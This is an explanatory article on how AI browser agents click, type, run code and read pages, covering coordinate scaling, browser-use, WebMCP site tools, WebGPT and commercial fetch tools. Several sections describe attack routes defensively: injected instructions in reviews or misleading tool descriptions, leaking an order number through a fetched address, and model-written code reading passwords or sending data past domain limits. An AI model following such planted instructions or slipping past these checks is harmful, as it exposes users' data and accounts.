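Playwright's commands differ in how much they check before acting. According to Playwright, its command for filling in a field requires the field to be visible, enabled and editable. The field can be covered by another element, because the command acts on the field directly instead of clicking on it. The commands for pressing individual keys make none of these checks. Similarly, Anthropic's toolset has `form_input`, which sets the value of a particular element, and `type`, which enters text wherever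 the focus is.

When an agent types text in the wrong place, the consequences depend on the text and the page. A delivery address in the discount code box is easy to correct, but a password in the search box may end up in the shop's records if the agent then presses Enter. On some webmail sites, single letters act as shortcuts when no text field has focus, so typing a sentence then could archive messages.

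The risk increases when the model sends several actions at once. To save time, Claude can return a click on the search box, the word "kettle" and the Enter key in a single reply, which Anthropic calls a batch action. The harness must run the three in order and stop at the first failure. It then tells the model which actions it skipped. If it continued after a failed click, it would type "kettle" into some other field and perhaps submit that form.

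If a person has to approve purchases, the harness must request approval before each action rather than once per batch, because one batch can fill in a payment form and submit it.

Stopping at the first failure helps only if the harness recognizes the failure. A click on a missing reference produces an error. But when the model clicks by position, a click that lands just beside the search box counts as a success, and the harness goes on to type.

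### Clicking by screen coordinates

In October 2024, Willison wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could now return the coordinates of a point in a screenshot. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do this reliably. An agent with this ability can use parts of a page for which the harness has no usable element. Anthropic's examples include canvases, embedded video, remote desktops and frames from other origins.

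Yin and colleagues used both methods in the same benchmark, with these formats for the model's replies:

| Action | With element ids | With coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Click | `click('a51')` | `mouse_click(x, y)` |
| Enter text | `fill('b22', 'hello')` | `keyboard_type('hello')` |
| Press a key | `press('48', 'Enter')` | `keyboard_press('Enter')` |
| Drag | `drag_and_drop('a1', 'b2')` | `mouse_drag_and_drop(x1, y1, x2, y2)` |
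| Choose from a drop-down list | `select_option('c3', 'California')` | no separate call |

In the id format, the call that enters text also identifies the field. In the coordinate format, the model has to click on the field before typing, so filling in a form takes more steps, and each click can miss.

Some drop-down lists are harder still because the operating system draws the menu, so a screenshot of the viewport does not include it. The list looks closed to the model however often it clicks. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends using the keyboard or changing the DOM directly in such cases.

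The two sets of agents also received different feedback. After each step, the text agents received their last action, any error message and the page's address. The screenshot agents received only the user's instruction and a new picture, so they had to recognize a failed click from the picture. This difference may explain some of the large gap between the text and screenshot agents' results on this benchmark.

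A coordinate click also lacks most of the protection that a reference provides. The harness can check that the point is inside the viewport, but it normally has no record of which element the model was targeting. If a cookie banner covers "Add to basket", Playwright will not click the button by reference, but a click at the same coordinates lands on the banner and may accept all the cookies. The coordinates also become wrong if the page moves, for example when a late-loading advertisement pushes the results down, whereas a reference still leads to the same button. Anthropic therefore recommends references wherever the accessibility tree is usable and coordinates for everything else. Playwright MCP can also click at a point, but Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse* gives the reference-based click as the default for buttons, links and form elements.

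### Scaling the coordinates

The model answers with a position in the screenshot it received, which is often smaller than the viewport. For the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic limits images to 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. The kettle shop's viewport, at 1,536 by 960, is narrow enough but contains about 1.47 million pixels, so the harness has to shrink the screenshot. Suppose it sends the model a 1,024 by 640 version.

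The model finds the "Add to basket" button in the small picture and answers (300, 200). The harness multiplies each number by the ratio of the viewport's size to the picture's size:

```
x = 300 × 1536 / 1024 = 450
y = 200 ×  960 /  640 = 300
```

It then sends the browser a click at (450, 300), the same mouse event that the reference ref_16 produced.

Other models give coordinates on a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000 in both directions, whatever the size or shape of the picture. On this grid the button is at about (293, 313), because 300 is 29.3% of 1,024 and 200 is 31.25% of 640. The harness converts this to viewport pixels by multiplying by 1,536/1,000 horizontally and 960/1,000 vertically, which gives (450.0, 300.5). Rounding to whole grid units shifts the click by less than a pixel here.

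The harness in Yin and colleagues' benchmark followed the format that each provider documents, and it also used a different viewport for each family of models:

| Model family | Coordinates in the reply | Viewport |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Pixels | 1,024 × 768 |
| GPT | Pixels | 1,600 × 900 |
| Gemini and Qwen | Grid from 0 to 1000 | 1,280 × 720 |

With the grid, the harness needs only the size of the viewport, but with pixels it also needs the exact size of the picture that the model processed.

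### When the scaling is wrong

If the harness doesn't scale the coordinates, it clicks at (300, 200), which is 150 pixels too far left and 100 too high. The error shrinks towards the top left corner. An answer of (20, 20) should become (30, 30), so an unscaled click may still hit a large menu button. Near the bottom right corner, the click misses by several hundred pixels. A developer who tests the agent only on a site's top menu could easily overlook the fault.

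Mixing up the two conventions produces a different pattern of error. If the harness treats the grid answer (293, 313) as pixels in the small picture, it multiplies both numbers by 1.5 and clicks at about (440, 470). The horizontal position is almost right, because the picture's width of 1,024 pixels is close to the grid's 1,000. But the click lands 170 pixels too low, perhaps on the next kettle in the list.

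Screenshots on Macs often have twice as many pixels in each direction as the browser's own coordinates, so the 1,536 by 960 viewport produces a 3,072 by 1,920 picture. If the harness shrinks this picture to 1,024 by 640 and then scales the model's answer back to the original picture's size, it multiplies by 3 and clicks at (900, 600). It should scale the answer to the viewport's size instead.

A screenshot can also change size after the harness sends it. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's tool, the company's servers shrank any screenshot above the size limit before the model processed it. The model then gave coordinates for the smaller image, but the harness applied them to the larger one. Anthropic called this mismatch the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. Anthropic says the newer version rejects an oversized screenshot with an error, so the developer learns of the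 problem before the agent clicks anything.

Even with correct scaling, shrinking the screenshot makes small targets hard to hit. In Anthropic's example, a checkbox is 16 pixels wide on a screen 3,840 pixels wide. When the screenshot is shrunk to 1,280 pixels wide, the checkbox is about five pixels across, so aiming three pixels from its centre misses it. Anthropic tried cutting the screenshot into tiles and drawing a coordinate grid over it, but neither helped consistently.

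Anthropic recommends a zoom tool, which gives the model an enlarged view of one part of the screen. After zooming, the model must still give coordinates relative to the full screenshot. For very small controls, Anthropic suggests using the Tab key or a keyboard shortcut instead of the mouse.

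## Agents that write code and websites that offer tools

An agent that chooses one click at a time needs a model call for nearly every page it visits. Two recent designs avoid many of these calls. In one, the model writes a short program that carries out many steps at once. In the other, the website supplies functions that the agent can call instead of working through the site's forms and buttons.

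### Code as the action

Browser Use released browser-use 1.0 on 10 November 2026. Its model now writes Python instead of choosing from a fixed list of actions. The harness runs the code in a REPL (read-eval-print loop), a session that executes each piece as it arrives and keeps the variables for the next. The code controls Chrome through CDP, using raw protocol commands or short helper functions. In *browser-use 1.0.8*, Zunic (2026) describes the model, the REPL and CDP as the whole agent.

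Suppose the user wants the cheapest kettle, and the kettle shop's search results now fill six pages. The model first writes a piece of code, called a cell, that opens the first page and prints some of its HTML to show how the shop marks up its products. It can then write the following cell. The shop and the program are invented, but `new_tab` and `js` are two of the project's helpers.

```
import time
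kettles = []
for page in range(1, 7):
    new_tab(f"https://cornerkitchen.example/search?q=kettle&page={page}")
    time.sleep(2)
    kettles += js("""
        [...document.querySelectorAll(".product")].map(p => ({
            name: p.querySelector("h3").textContent,
            price: Number(p.querySelector(".price").textContent.slice(1)),
            url: p.querySelector("a").href
        }))
    """)
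print(len(kettles), min(kettles, key=lambda k: k["price"]))
```

The loop opens each page of results and waits two seconds. `js` then runs JavaScript in the page, which collects the name, price and link of every product and hands them back to Python. The harness returns only what the cell printed:

```
68 {'name': 'Travel kettle, 0.5 litres', 'price': 14.5,
    'url': 'https://cornerkitchen.example/p/311'}
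```

A third cell opens that product's page, clicks "Add to basket" and prints the text of the basket link. The model reads the output and ends the task, so the job takes four model calls.

According to Browser Use's *All Parameters*, the older agent could also return several actions at once, up to four by default, and the harness ran them until the page changed. This saved calls when the agent filled in a form, but not when it clicked "Next", because each click loaded a new page that the model had to read. The older agent would need nine calls: one to search, five to click through the results, one to open the cheapest kettle, one to add it to the basket and one to finish. With sixty pages of results it would need 63 calls, while the code-writing agent would still need four.

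These counts assume that the code works. If the fourth page takes three seconds to load, the cell skips the twelve kettles on that page and prints 56 instead of 68, with no error message. If the shop displays a struck-out old price before the new one, the cell may record the old price for every reduced kettle. A model that read the pages might notice either problem, but here it receives only one line of output. When the code raises an error, Python returns a message that usually gives the model enough information to correct the cell.

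In browser-use's faster mode, called "ultrafast", the agent still acts on element ids from the accessibility tree. This mode is the default for two of the company's model settings, `bu-fast` and `bu-ultrafast`, which both run OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. For a task of two or three clicks, a program would save few calls anyway.

### The case for dropping the action list

Browser Use's *Changelog* describes CodeAgent, released with version 0.9.0, which writes code for jobs such as extracting 1,000 products and filtering them by price. Later, version 3.0 of Browser Use's command-line tool replaced a fixed list of browser actions with free use of Python.

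In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, Gregor Zunic, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, argues against ready-made click and scroll functions because each one reflects a developer's guess about what the model will need, and the model has to work around wrong guesses. He also argues that models already know CDP from their training text, so a harness can give them the protocol directly. The company's first harness had thousands of lines of code for extracting elements and wrapping clicks. Its replacement had about 600 lines, and the agent could edit its own helper functions.

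In Zunic's main example, the developers had forgotten to write a function for uploading files. The agent found no such function among the helpers, so it wrote one with a CDP command and uploaded the file. It then tried a 12 MB file, hit a limit of about 10 MB on messages to the browser, and switched to sending the file in pieces. An agent limited to a fixed list of actions would have been stuck once it found no upload function.

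Other companies offer similar tools. OpenAI's guide to computer use includes a tool with which the model runs Python in a persistent session, and Cloudflare's *Browser agent* has the model write JavaScript that sends CDP commands. With Stagehand, a library for browser automation, the model writes a script once, and later runs follow the script without a model call for each step. If a change to the site breaks a step, the developer asks the model to repair it. Before version 1.0, Browser Use could also replay a successful run's clicks and typing with new values. If the page had changed, the replay stopped at the first step it could not match, possibly after submitting a form.

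### Measured savings

Zunic offered a computer to the first person who found a task the new harness failed on, apart from CAPTCHAs and two-factor logins. Browser Use later found many such tasks when it tested the harness on a benchmark it had built from very hard tasks. The company's *browser-harness 0.1.14* (2026) compares four browser tools, each used by the same coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Luna, and run once on 100 tasks. Browser Harness is the engine inside browser-use 1.0.

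| Tool | Mean score (0–100) | Fully solved | Median input tokens | Median model cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Harness | 60.4 | 11% | 2.1 million | $0.042 | 9.0 min |
| Playwright MCP | 60.0 | 11% | 4.4 million | $0.066 | 8.3 min |
| Chrome DevTools MCP | 61.0 | 11% | 6.7 million | $0.097 | 8.7 min |
| agent-browser | 56.3 | 9% | 3.3 million | $0.056 | 11.2 min |

The differences in score are small enough to be due to chance. Browser Harness used less than half as many input tokens as Playwright MCP and cost about a third less, but it took slightly longer, possibly because a program takes longer to write than a click command. Codex controlled the engine in this test, so the complete browser-use 1.0 agent may perform differently.

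Enrizky reports a similar pattern from a much smaller test of OpenBrowser, a rival tool that also has the model write Python. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved all six tasks with each of four tools, and OpenBrowser used 2.6 times fewer tokens on average. In both tests, companies or developers were measuring their own products. Writing code saved tokens in both, but neither showed that it raises the success rate.

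### What code costs in safety

A fixed action list limits the damage an agent can do. An agent that can only click, type and scroll cannot open a private file on the user's computer or contact a server outside the browser. An agent that can run Python can do both, with the permissions of the user's account.

A developer can give browser-use a password under a name and restrict it to one website. The model then writes `type_secret('password')`, and the harness replaces the real value with a placeholder wherever it would appear in the task, the cell output or the result. But Zunic warns that Python written by the model can read the value. JavaScript can also read it from the field after the agent has typed it, and a screenshot may show it. A filter that looks for the password's exact text would miss it if the code reversed the letters first.

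The domain limits have similar gaps. Suppose a developer allows only the kettle shop's domain. The helpers reject any other address, and in most modes the browser blocks links, redirects and pop-ups that lead elsewhere. After each cell, the harness also blanks any of the agent's tabs that are still on a forbidden page. However, the shop's page can load images and frames from other hosts, and the harness restricts Python's own network connections only in one helper, `http_get`. A few lines of ordinary Python could therefore send the user's order history to any server.

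Zunic calls the domain limits "a guard for an aligned model, not a sandbox". They keep an aligned model, meaning one that is trying to do what the user wants, from opening the wrong site by mistake. A sandbox would also contain a model that was trying to get out, as it might after a prompt injection.

The protection is weakest when the agent uses the Chrome window the user already has open, with all its logins. In that mode the browser itself does not block forbidden addresses, because blocking them would require a second debugging connection, which would make Chrome ask the user for permission again. The user also approves access to the whole browser at once, whereas Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT's browser extension normally ask for approval site by site.

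When browser-use starts its own local Chrome, it opens a debugging port that has no password, so other users of a shared computer can connect to that browser and use its logins. If the agent runs in the company's cloud browser, anyone who has the link to the live view can control it.

Zunic advises running untrusted tasks in a container or a virtual machine to keep the code away from the rest of the computer. Neither would protect accounts that are logged in on the agent's browser. Cloudflare goes further by running the model's code in an isolated environment without network access and giving it a browser with no cookies. The code can still open any page through the browser, but it has no account to misuse and no files to steal. Without the user's accounts, it also could not do legitimate tasks that need them, such as buying something with a saved card.

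OpenAI leaves isolation to developers, whose execution environment has to enforce limits and permission rules. Approving a whole cell of code at once is riskier than approving a batch of clicks, because a loop in the code can press "Buy" ten times. After each run, browser-use has the same model check the record for signs of prompt injection, but any purchase has already gone through by then.

### How a website declares a tool

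WebMCP reduces the number of steps in a different way. It takes its name from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect language models to outside tools, which usually run as separate programs. With WebMCP, the web page itself provides the tools. The kettle shop could declare one like this:

```
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "add_to_basket",
  description: "Add a product to the shopping basket.",
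  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      productId: { type: "string" },
      quantity: { type: "number" }
    },
    required: ["productId"]
  },
  execute: async ({ productId, quantity }) => {
    await basket.add(productId, quantity ?? 1);
    return `The basket now holds ${basket.count} item(s).`;
  }
});
```

The name and description tell the model what the tool is for, and the input schema specifies what information the tool needs. The last part is ordinary JavaScript that runs in the shop's page. Here it calls the same function as the "Add to basket" button, so the shop has little new code to write.

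For a simple form, the shop can add attributes to the HTML instead. *What Is WebMCP?*, a guide on a website that lists MCP tools, shows the same tool declared both ways. In the HTML version, `tooldescription` describes the form, `toolparamdescription` describes a field, and `toolautosubmit` lets the form submit automatically once the agent has filled it in.

### How an agent finds and calls it

The agent has to open a page to find out whether it offers tools. It can then request a list of them with `getTools()`, a function described in Klepper and Beaufort's *Imperative API* (2026). Each entry contains the tool's name, description, input schema and origin. The harness passes this list to the model. Gemini in Chrome sends the model every tool on each turn of its loop, according to the June minutes of the group that develops WebMCP (W3C, *WebML CG Teleconference*, 2026). A site with dozens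 of tools would therefore add to the cost of every step.

To buy the steel kettle, the model replies with a call such as this:

```
add_to_basket { productId: "steel-17", quantity: 1 }
```

The browser runs the shop's function with these inputs and returns its message to the model. The model no longer has to tell apart two buttons with the same name, and a cookie banner cannot block the action. The function can also wait until the shop's server has confirmed the change, so the harness does not have to estimate when the basket has updated. The model still needs the right product id, which it might get from another tool that searches the catalogue.

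Some pages load their tools late, so an agent may request the list too early. From version 160, Chrome lets a page tell agents to wait up to ten seconds. A frame from another origin can register tools only if the surrounding page allows it, and each tool is available to that page only if the frame's site has shared it with the page's origin.

### ChatGPT's site tools

OpenAI uses WebMCP in the browser built into ChatGPT's desktop app and calls the feature "site tools". When a page offers tools, an arrow appears in the address bar. The user can click the arrow to see what each tool does and whether it only reads information or makes changes. The arrow turns blue while ChatGPT is using a tool. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists uses such as editing a shared document, building a travel itinerary and updating a shopping cart.

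ChatGPT asks the user for permission to use the website and then calls any tool that fits the request, so the user does not have to choose one. The tool runs in the page the user has open, in the user's logged-in session. The built-in browser keeps its logins separate from Chrome's.

Site tools do not work in Chrome, and ChatGPT cannot use tools that only an embedded frame provides. A tool is available only while its page is open. If a website has no tool for a request, ChatGPT can browse the site in the ordinary way instead. This will happen often, because each website decides which tools to offer, and a shop may well provide one for adding a warranty but none for cancelling it.

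### When a tool's description is misleading

The website supplies everything the model receives about a tool, including the message that reports the result. A dishonest shop could describe a tool as "Check delivery dates" but have it place an order and return a date. The shop could also put a false label on a button, but a user who is watching may notice an order form, which a tool call may not show. OpenAI warns that site tools may do things that no visible part of the page does, and names data theft and prompt injection among the risks.

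A site can also use a tool to collect more information than the task requires. If the kettle shop adds an input called "reason for purchase", the model may fill it with something the user mentioned earlier in the conversation, such as a relative's illness. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026), the notice that proposed testing WebMCP in Chrome, leaves it to agents to get the user's consent before sending sensitive information to a site.

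WebMCP lets a site attach safety labels to its tools. One label marks a tool that only reads information, another marks a tool with serious or irreversible effects, such as booking a flight, and a third marks output that may contain untrusted text, such as customer reviews. All three are off by default. A shop that forgets the third label will pass its reviews to the agent unmarked, along with any instructions planted in them, and a dishonest shop can label its ordering tool as read-only.

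If an agent relied only on the labels, the website would decide when the user is asked to confirm an action. Google's (2026) example extension for developers always treats the labels as accurate, to demonstrate their effect. Before each call, ChatGPT reviews the tool and the information the tool would receive, and it asks the user to confirm purchases and other sensitive actions regardless of the website's instructions. If a tool requests information from outside the current page, ChatGPT asks the user to verify the request. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the review detects a misleading tool.

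### Standards status and browser support

WebMCP is still a proposal. Editors from Microsoft and Google are writing it in the Web Machine Learning Community Group, part of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's standards. The group's draft report, *WebMCP*, is not a W3C standard or on the track to become one. MCP Playground's *WebMCP in 2026* (2026) dates the current draft to 26 August.

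In June 2026 the group was preparing to move its work on WebMCP to a W3C working group, which can produce formal standards. Mozilla's representative had no strong opinion but thought the move made sense. Apple's early feedback also favored moving the work out of its current group. Neither response was a commitment to build WebMCP into the company's browser, and in May Chromium's engineers had recorded "No signal" for the engines behind Firefox and Safari.

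By 20 August, W3C's reviewers for web architecture, privacy and security had not yet given their conclusions on WebMCP, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the minutes of that day's meeting. The architecture review was labelled "Missing: Multi-stakeholder support". Dominic Farolino, who filed the privacy and security requests, said that security was one of the biggest sticking points, partly because newcomers confused WebMCP's risks with those of MCP. Another W3C group was drafting a list of possible attacks.

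Chrome supports WebMCP through an origin trial, in which a website registers to use an experimental feature with its visitors. Chromium's engineers planned to run the trial from version 149 to 156 and estimated a general release in version 157. On 26 November, Google's guide still listed WebMCP as an origin trial and subject to change. Microsoft has run a separate trial for Edge, and its registration page, *WebMCP*, lists an expiry date of 17 November. React, Angular and Vue, three popular toolkits for building websites, have experimental support for WebMCP.

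There is little evidence of the benefits. At its developer conference in May, Google (2026) said that agents could use such tools to finish complex tasks in seconds and more reliably, but gave no measurements. The Chrome trial is meant to collect measurements, including how often agents call the tools and how long the calls take. Websites also have to do some work before anyone benefits, and Google expects complex sites will need to restructure part of their code.

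An agent that writes code could use these tools too. Chromium's engineers have added WebMCP commands to CDP that can list a page's tools and call them, though the commands are intended for debugging. A cell of Python could in principle search the kettle shop's catalogue and fill the basket with two tool calls. The code would also bypass any check that a product such as ChatGPT makes before each call, unless the harness added its own.

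## How commercial assistants read web pages

When a user asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini how long the steel kettle's guarantee lasts, the assistant can usually answer with a fetching tool, without clicking anything. The commands in today's tools closely resemble those of WebGPT, OpenAI's question-answering system from 2021.

### WebGPT's text browser

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) took most of its questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step, the model received a text summary containing the question, its past actions and the part of the page at its current position. It had to reply with a command in a fixed format, such as `Find in page: guarantee`. Other commands let it run a search, open a link by its number, save a quotation, scroll by up to three steps, or return to the top of the page or to the previous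 page. It could stop browsing by moving on to its answer or by rejecting the question as nonsensical or controversial.

The search command sent the query to Bing. When the model followed a link, a script downloaded the page's HTML, simplified it with Mozilla's Readability.js library and converted the result to plain text. Each link kept its wording and got a number for the model to use. The model received each image's alt text, the short description that web developers write for blind users, instead of the image itself. The researchers removed links to Reddit and Quora so that the model could not simply copy other people's answers.

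The model started every step with a fresh context, so it lost the text of a page once it moved on. To keep a passage, it had to repeat the text in a quote command. The harness checked that the passage appeared on the page, then saved it with the page's title and domain. Browsing stopped when the model gave an end command or reached a limit on the number of actions or the total length of the quotes. The model then wrote its answer using only the question and the saved quotes. This procedure ruled out invented quotations, but the model could still misread a real one, or save a sentence without the exception that followed it.

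GPT-3 could not yet use these commands, so contractors first answered questions in the same browser, and the model learned to imitate about 6,000 of their sessions. Contractors also compared pairs of answers about 21,500 times, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. In the best version, WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and the second model chose one. Contractors preferred the chosen answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. The contractors comparing answers judged whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim, but they did not have to research the claims themselves, so an answer that repeated a mistake from a convincing page could still get a good rating.

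### The gpt-oss browser tool

The closest published descendant of WebGPT's browser belongs to gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of models with downloadable weights. OpenAI (2025) gives the full definition of the browser tool that the company trained these models to use. It has three functions: `search`, `open` and `find`. To answer the question about the guarantee, a model might make four calls:

```
search { query: "Corner Kitchen steel kettle guarantee" }
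open   { id: 2 }
find   { pattern: "guarantee" }
open   { loc: 140, num_lines: 20 }
```

The first call returns up to ten results, each with a numbered link, and the second opens link 2. The third searches that page for the exact word, so it would miss a paragraph that uses "warranty" instead. The last call has no link number, so it moves to line 140 of the page already open and displays 20 lines. This replaces WebGPT's scroll commands.

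The model receives only part of a long page at a time. In the example on the project page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the model reads the first 50 lines and then the next 20. The tool keeps a copy of the page, so the model can read other parts without downloading it again. Reading in portions saves tokens, but a model that finds "two-year guarantee" in line 30 may stop there and miss a later line that excludes the heating element.

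With this tool, the model cites a source by adding a marker to its answer instead of using a quote command. The marker identifies the page and lines the model relied on, such as lines 9 to 11 of the sixth page display. This takes far fewer tokens than copying out the passage. But the model can easily give the wrong line numbers, whereas a WebGPT quote had to match the page's text.

The `open` function also accepts a complete web address, so a gpt-oss model can request a page that no search has returned, whereas WebGPT could only search or follow links. OpenAI warns that the published code is for education, not real products, and developers have to connect it to their own web service. The code includes connections to two search companies, You.com and Exa, and the text the model receives depends on which service is used.

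OpenAI's current search tool for developers follows the same pattern. According to OpenAI's guide to web search, the tool records three kinds of action: `search`, `open_page` and `find_in_page`. Only reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, can use the last two.

### How a page reaches ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google document their web tools for developers who build on their models. OpenAI's tool searches and opens pages. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* and Google's *URL context* describe tools that read the pages at particular addresses, which can come from the user or from a separate search tool. The companies' own chat apps may use different settings.

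| | OpenAI web search | Claude web fetch | Gemini URL context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live page or stored copy | Live access by default; developers can allow stored copies only | Stored copies allowed by default; developers can require a fresh one | Google's stored copy first, live page only if there is none |
| Runs the page's scripts | Not disclosed | No | Not disclosed |
| Limit on long pages | A standard token budget of undisclosed size | A token limit that the developer sets | 34 MB per address; any token limit not disclosed |
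| Second model summarizes first | Not disclosed | None described; Claude can filter the text with code | Not disclosed |
| Citation | Page address, title and place in the answer | Optional; the exact passage in the page | Page address, title and place in the answer |

Gemini's tool downloads the live page only if Google's index has no copy, so it may use an outdated copy. If the kettle shop cut its price this morning, Gemini may report yesterday's price. Google Cloud's *URL context* warns that some of the information may be stale, and neither of Google's guides describes a way to make the tool download the live page.

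Claude's tool also stores pages, and each result includes when the tool retrieved the content. Anthropic's newer documentation describes a setting that bypasses the stored copy. The company recommends it only when the user asks for the latest version or the source changes quickly, because a new download takes longer. OpenAI does not say whether its tool ever uses stored copies when live access is on.

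### Pages that arrive incomplete

Many online shops send a nearly empty page and use scripts to fill in the prices, reviews and stock levels. Anthropic states that its web fetch tool does not support pages built this way with JavaScript. In *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a developer publishing as rhyannonjoy tried the tool on a long programming tutorial whose instructions were in tabs created by a script. Claude received the title, a notice and a menu placeholder, but none of the instructions, and it correctly identified what was missing. If it had not noticed the gap, it might have concluded that the tutorial did not cover the subject.

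In the same test, a limit of 5,000 tokens cut the text off in the middle of a link in the site's navigation menu, before the tutorial began. For comparison, Anthropic estimates about 2,500 tokens for an average web page of 10 kB, 25,000 for a large page of documentation and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF form. The plain Markdown version of another page on the site was 60–65% shorter than the HTML version and had no menus. The lengths are Claude's own estimates of what it received, so they are approximate.

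OpenAI gives developers two settings that control how much web text the model receives. One offers low, medium or high amounts of search material, but OpenAI does not specify the number of tokens for each. The other removes the standard cap on returned text, for research that involves many pages. OpenAI does not publish the size of this cap, so developers cannot know in advance whether the model will receive the end of a long page.

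Google's 34 MB limit is too large to indicate how much the model reads, since 34 MB of plain text would be about 8.5 million tokens by Anthropic's rough conversion. Some smaller limit presumably applies, but Google does not describe it. The tool also accepts at most 20 addresses per request. In a second test, rhyannonjoy found that a request with 21 addresses failed completely, so Gemini received none of the pages (*Key Findings for Gemini’s URL Context Tool, Gemini-interpreted*). This is safer than silently dropping the last page.

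Google's tool cannot read paywalled pages, pages that require a login, or Google Docs files. Its documentation also excludes YouTube videos, but rhyannonjoy's requests for one succeeded.

### Summaries and filters before the model reads

A company could also have a smaller, cheaper model summarize each page for the main model. That would save tokens, but the summary might omit the sentence that excludes the heating element. The main model could not detect the omission, and the citation would still lead to the right page.

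According to Anthropic, Claude receives the full fetched text, up to the token limit. In newer versions of the tool, Claude can first write a short program to keep only the relevant parts. Like the pruning rules in browser agents, such a program can discard relevant text. For example, a program that keeps only paragraphs containing "guarantee" would discard one that begins "We will repair your kettle free of charge for two years".

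Neither OpenAI nor Google discloses whether a second model summarizes pages. According to OpenAI's guide, in its fastest kind of search the model "simply passes along the search tool's responses". This suggests that the search tool does some of the writing, but OpenAI does not explain how the tool produces those responses.

### How the assistants attach citations

Citations from OpenAI's and Google's tools link a specific part of the answer to a web page, but the user still has to find the relevant passage there. Claude's citations for fetched pages also include the quoted passage and its character positions in the fetched text, so an app can display the passage next to the claim. Developers have to turn these citations on, whereas citations for Claude's web search are always on.

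A page can also influence an answer without being cited. OpenAI therefore gives developers a separate list of every URL the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. None of these formats guarantees that the page supports the claim.

### Which addresses the model may open

Even a fetching tool can leak information, because a web address can contain data. If the model follows a planted instruction to open an attacker's address with the user's order number added to the end, the request delivers that number to the attacker's server.

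Anthropic reduces this risk by letting Claude fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those in the user's message or in search results. The tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and advises developers to limit the tool to trusted sites, or switch it off, if the conversation contains sensitive data. A drawback of allowing only addresses from the conversation is that Claude cannot try a likely one, such as "/guarantee" for the shop's guarantee terms.

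### Extensions that read the user's open tabs

A browser extension gives an assistant much more than a fetching tool does, because it reads the page as the user's own browser displays it, after the scripts have run and with the user logged in. The user must first accept a list of Chrome permissions. The table compares the main permissions listed in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* and OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*. Both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use the OpenAI extension.

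| What it allows | Claude in Chrome | OpenAI's extension |
|---|---|---|
| Click, type and take screenshots | `debugger` | Access the page debugger |
| Read text on web pages | `scripting` | Read and change all data on all websites |
| Manage tabs and tab groups | `tabs`, `tabGroups` | View and manage tab groups |
| Download files | `downloads` | Manage downloads |
| Communicate with other programs on the computer | `nativeMessaging` | Communicate with cooperating native applications |
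| Read and change browsing history | not listed | Yes, for all signed-in devices |
| Read and change bookmarks | not listed | Yes |
| Notice when the user is on a high-risk site | `webNavigation` | not listed |

The rows match only roughly because Anthropic uses Chrome's technical names for permissions, while OpenAI uses the wording of Chrome's permission prompt. Claude in Chrome also requests several minor permissions, such as those for saving preferences, running scheduled tasks and reading the screen size so that clicks land in the right place.

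The debugger permission is the most powerful because it lets the extension send CDP commands to the browser. The user accepts it once, when installing the extension, and it is not limited to one shop or task. OpenAI's extension then asks for approval before it uses each new website, but Chrome has already given it access to every site, so a user who refuses access to a bank's site depends on OpenAI's software to respect the refusal.

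Browsing history can contain sensitive information, including search terms, the addresses of a company's internal pages and activity from the user's other devices. OpenAI's extension needs the user's permission each time it uses the history, and the user cannot grant permanent access. OpenAI warns that a malicious page could increase the risk of the agent copying this information elsewhere.

### What the company receives

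The model runs on the company's servers, so the extension has to send whatever it reads from the user's computer to those servers, as text or as an image. If the user asks the assistant to compare kettles in three open tabs, one of the pages may also show the user's name, delivery address and recent orders. A fetching tool would normally receive the logged-out version of that page.

OpenAI stores browser activity that becomes part of the conversation, including text from pages, screenshots, tool calls and summaries. It does not keep a separate, complete record of what the extension does in Chrome, but the stored activity could still include a large amount of private material if the task involves reading email. The user's ordinary data settings for ChatGPT and Codex apply to the stored activity.

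Claude in Chrome has a side panel that can read the current tab without further setup. The user can let Claude work with several tabs by dragging them into its tab group. Anthropic saves each side panel session to the user's account on Max and Team plans, and is extending this to Pro plans. The user can continue a saved session later on a phone. The guide does not specify which page contents a saved session includes.

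Claude can use a website that requires a login without receiving the user's password. The password manager 1Password supports this in a test version for Macs. The user approves a login with a fingerprint or similar check, and 1Password fills in the details directly. Claude can read the account once the login has succeeded.

### Browsers in the cloud and Comet's screenshots

ChatGPT can also work in two browsers that are separate from the user's Chrome. In the desktop app's built-in browser, the user can follow the work and mark parts of a page for ChatGPT to change, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The cloud browser runs remotely and can continue a task in the background.

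When the browser runs on the user's computer, the website sends the page there, and the assistant's company receives only the parts that the harness forwards. A cloud browser runs on a remote machine, which receives the whole page. If the user signs in to the kettle shop there, the session cookie is also on that machine, but the agent cannot reach the accounts that are open in the user's own Chrome.

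Comet, Perplexity's browser, runs on the user's computer but depends on Perplexity's servers for every decision. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) describes how Comet's assistant searches for a product on Amazon. The assistant takes a screenshot of the browser view and sends it to the servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser carries out the instructions and contacts Amazon, then the process repeats with a new screenshot.

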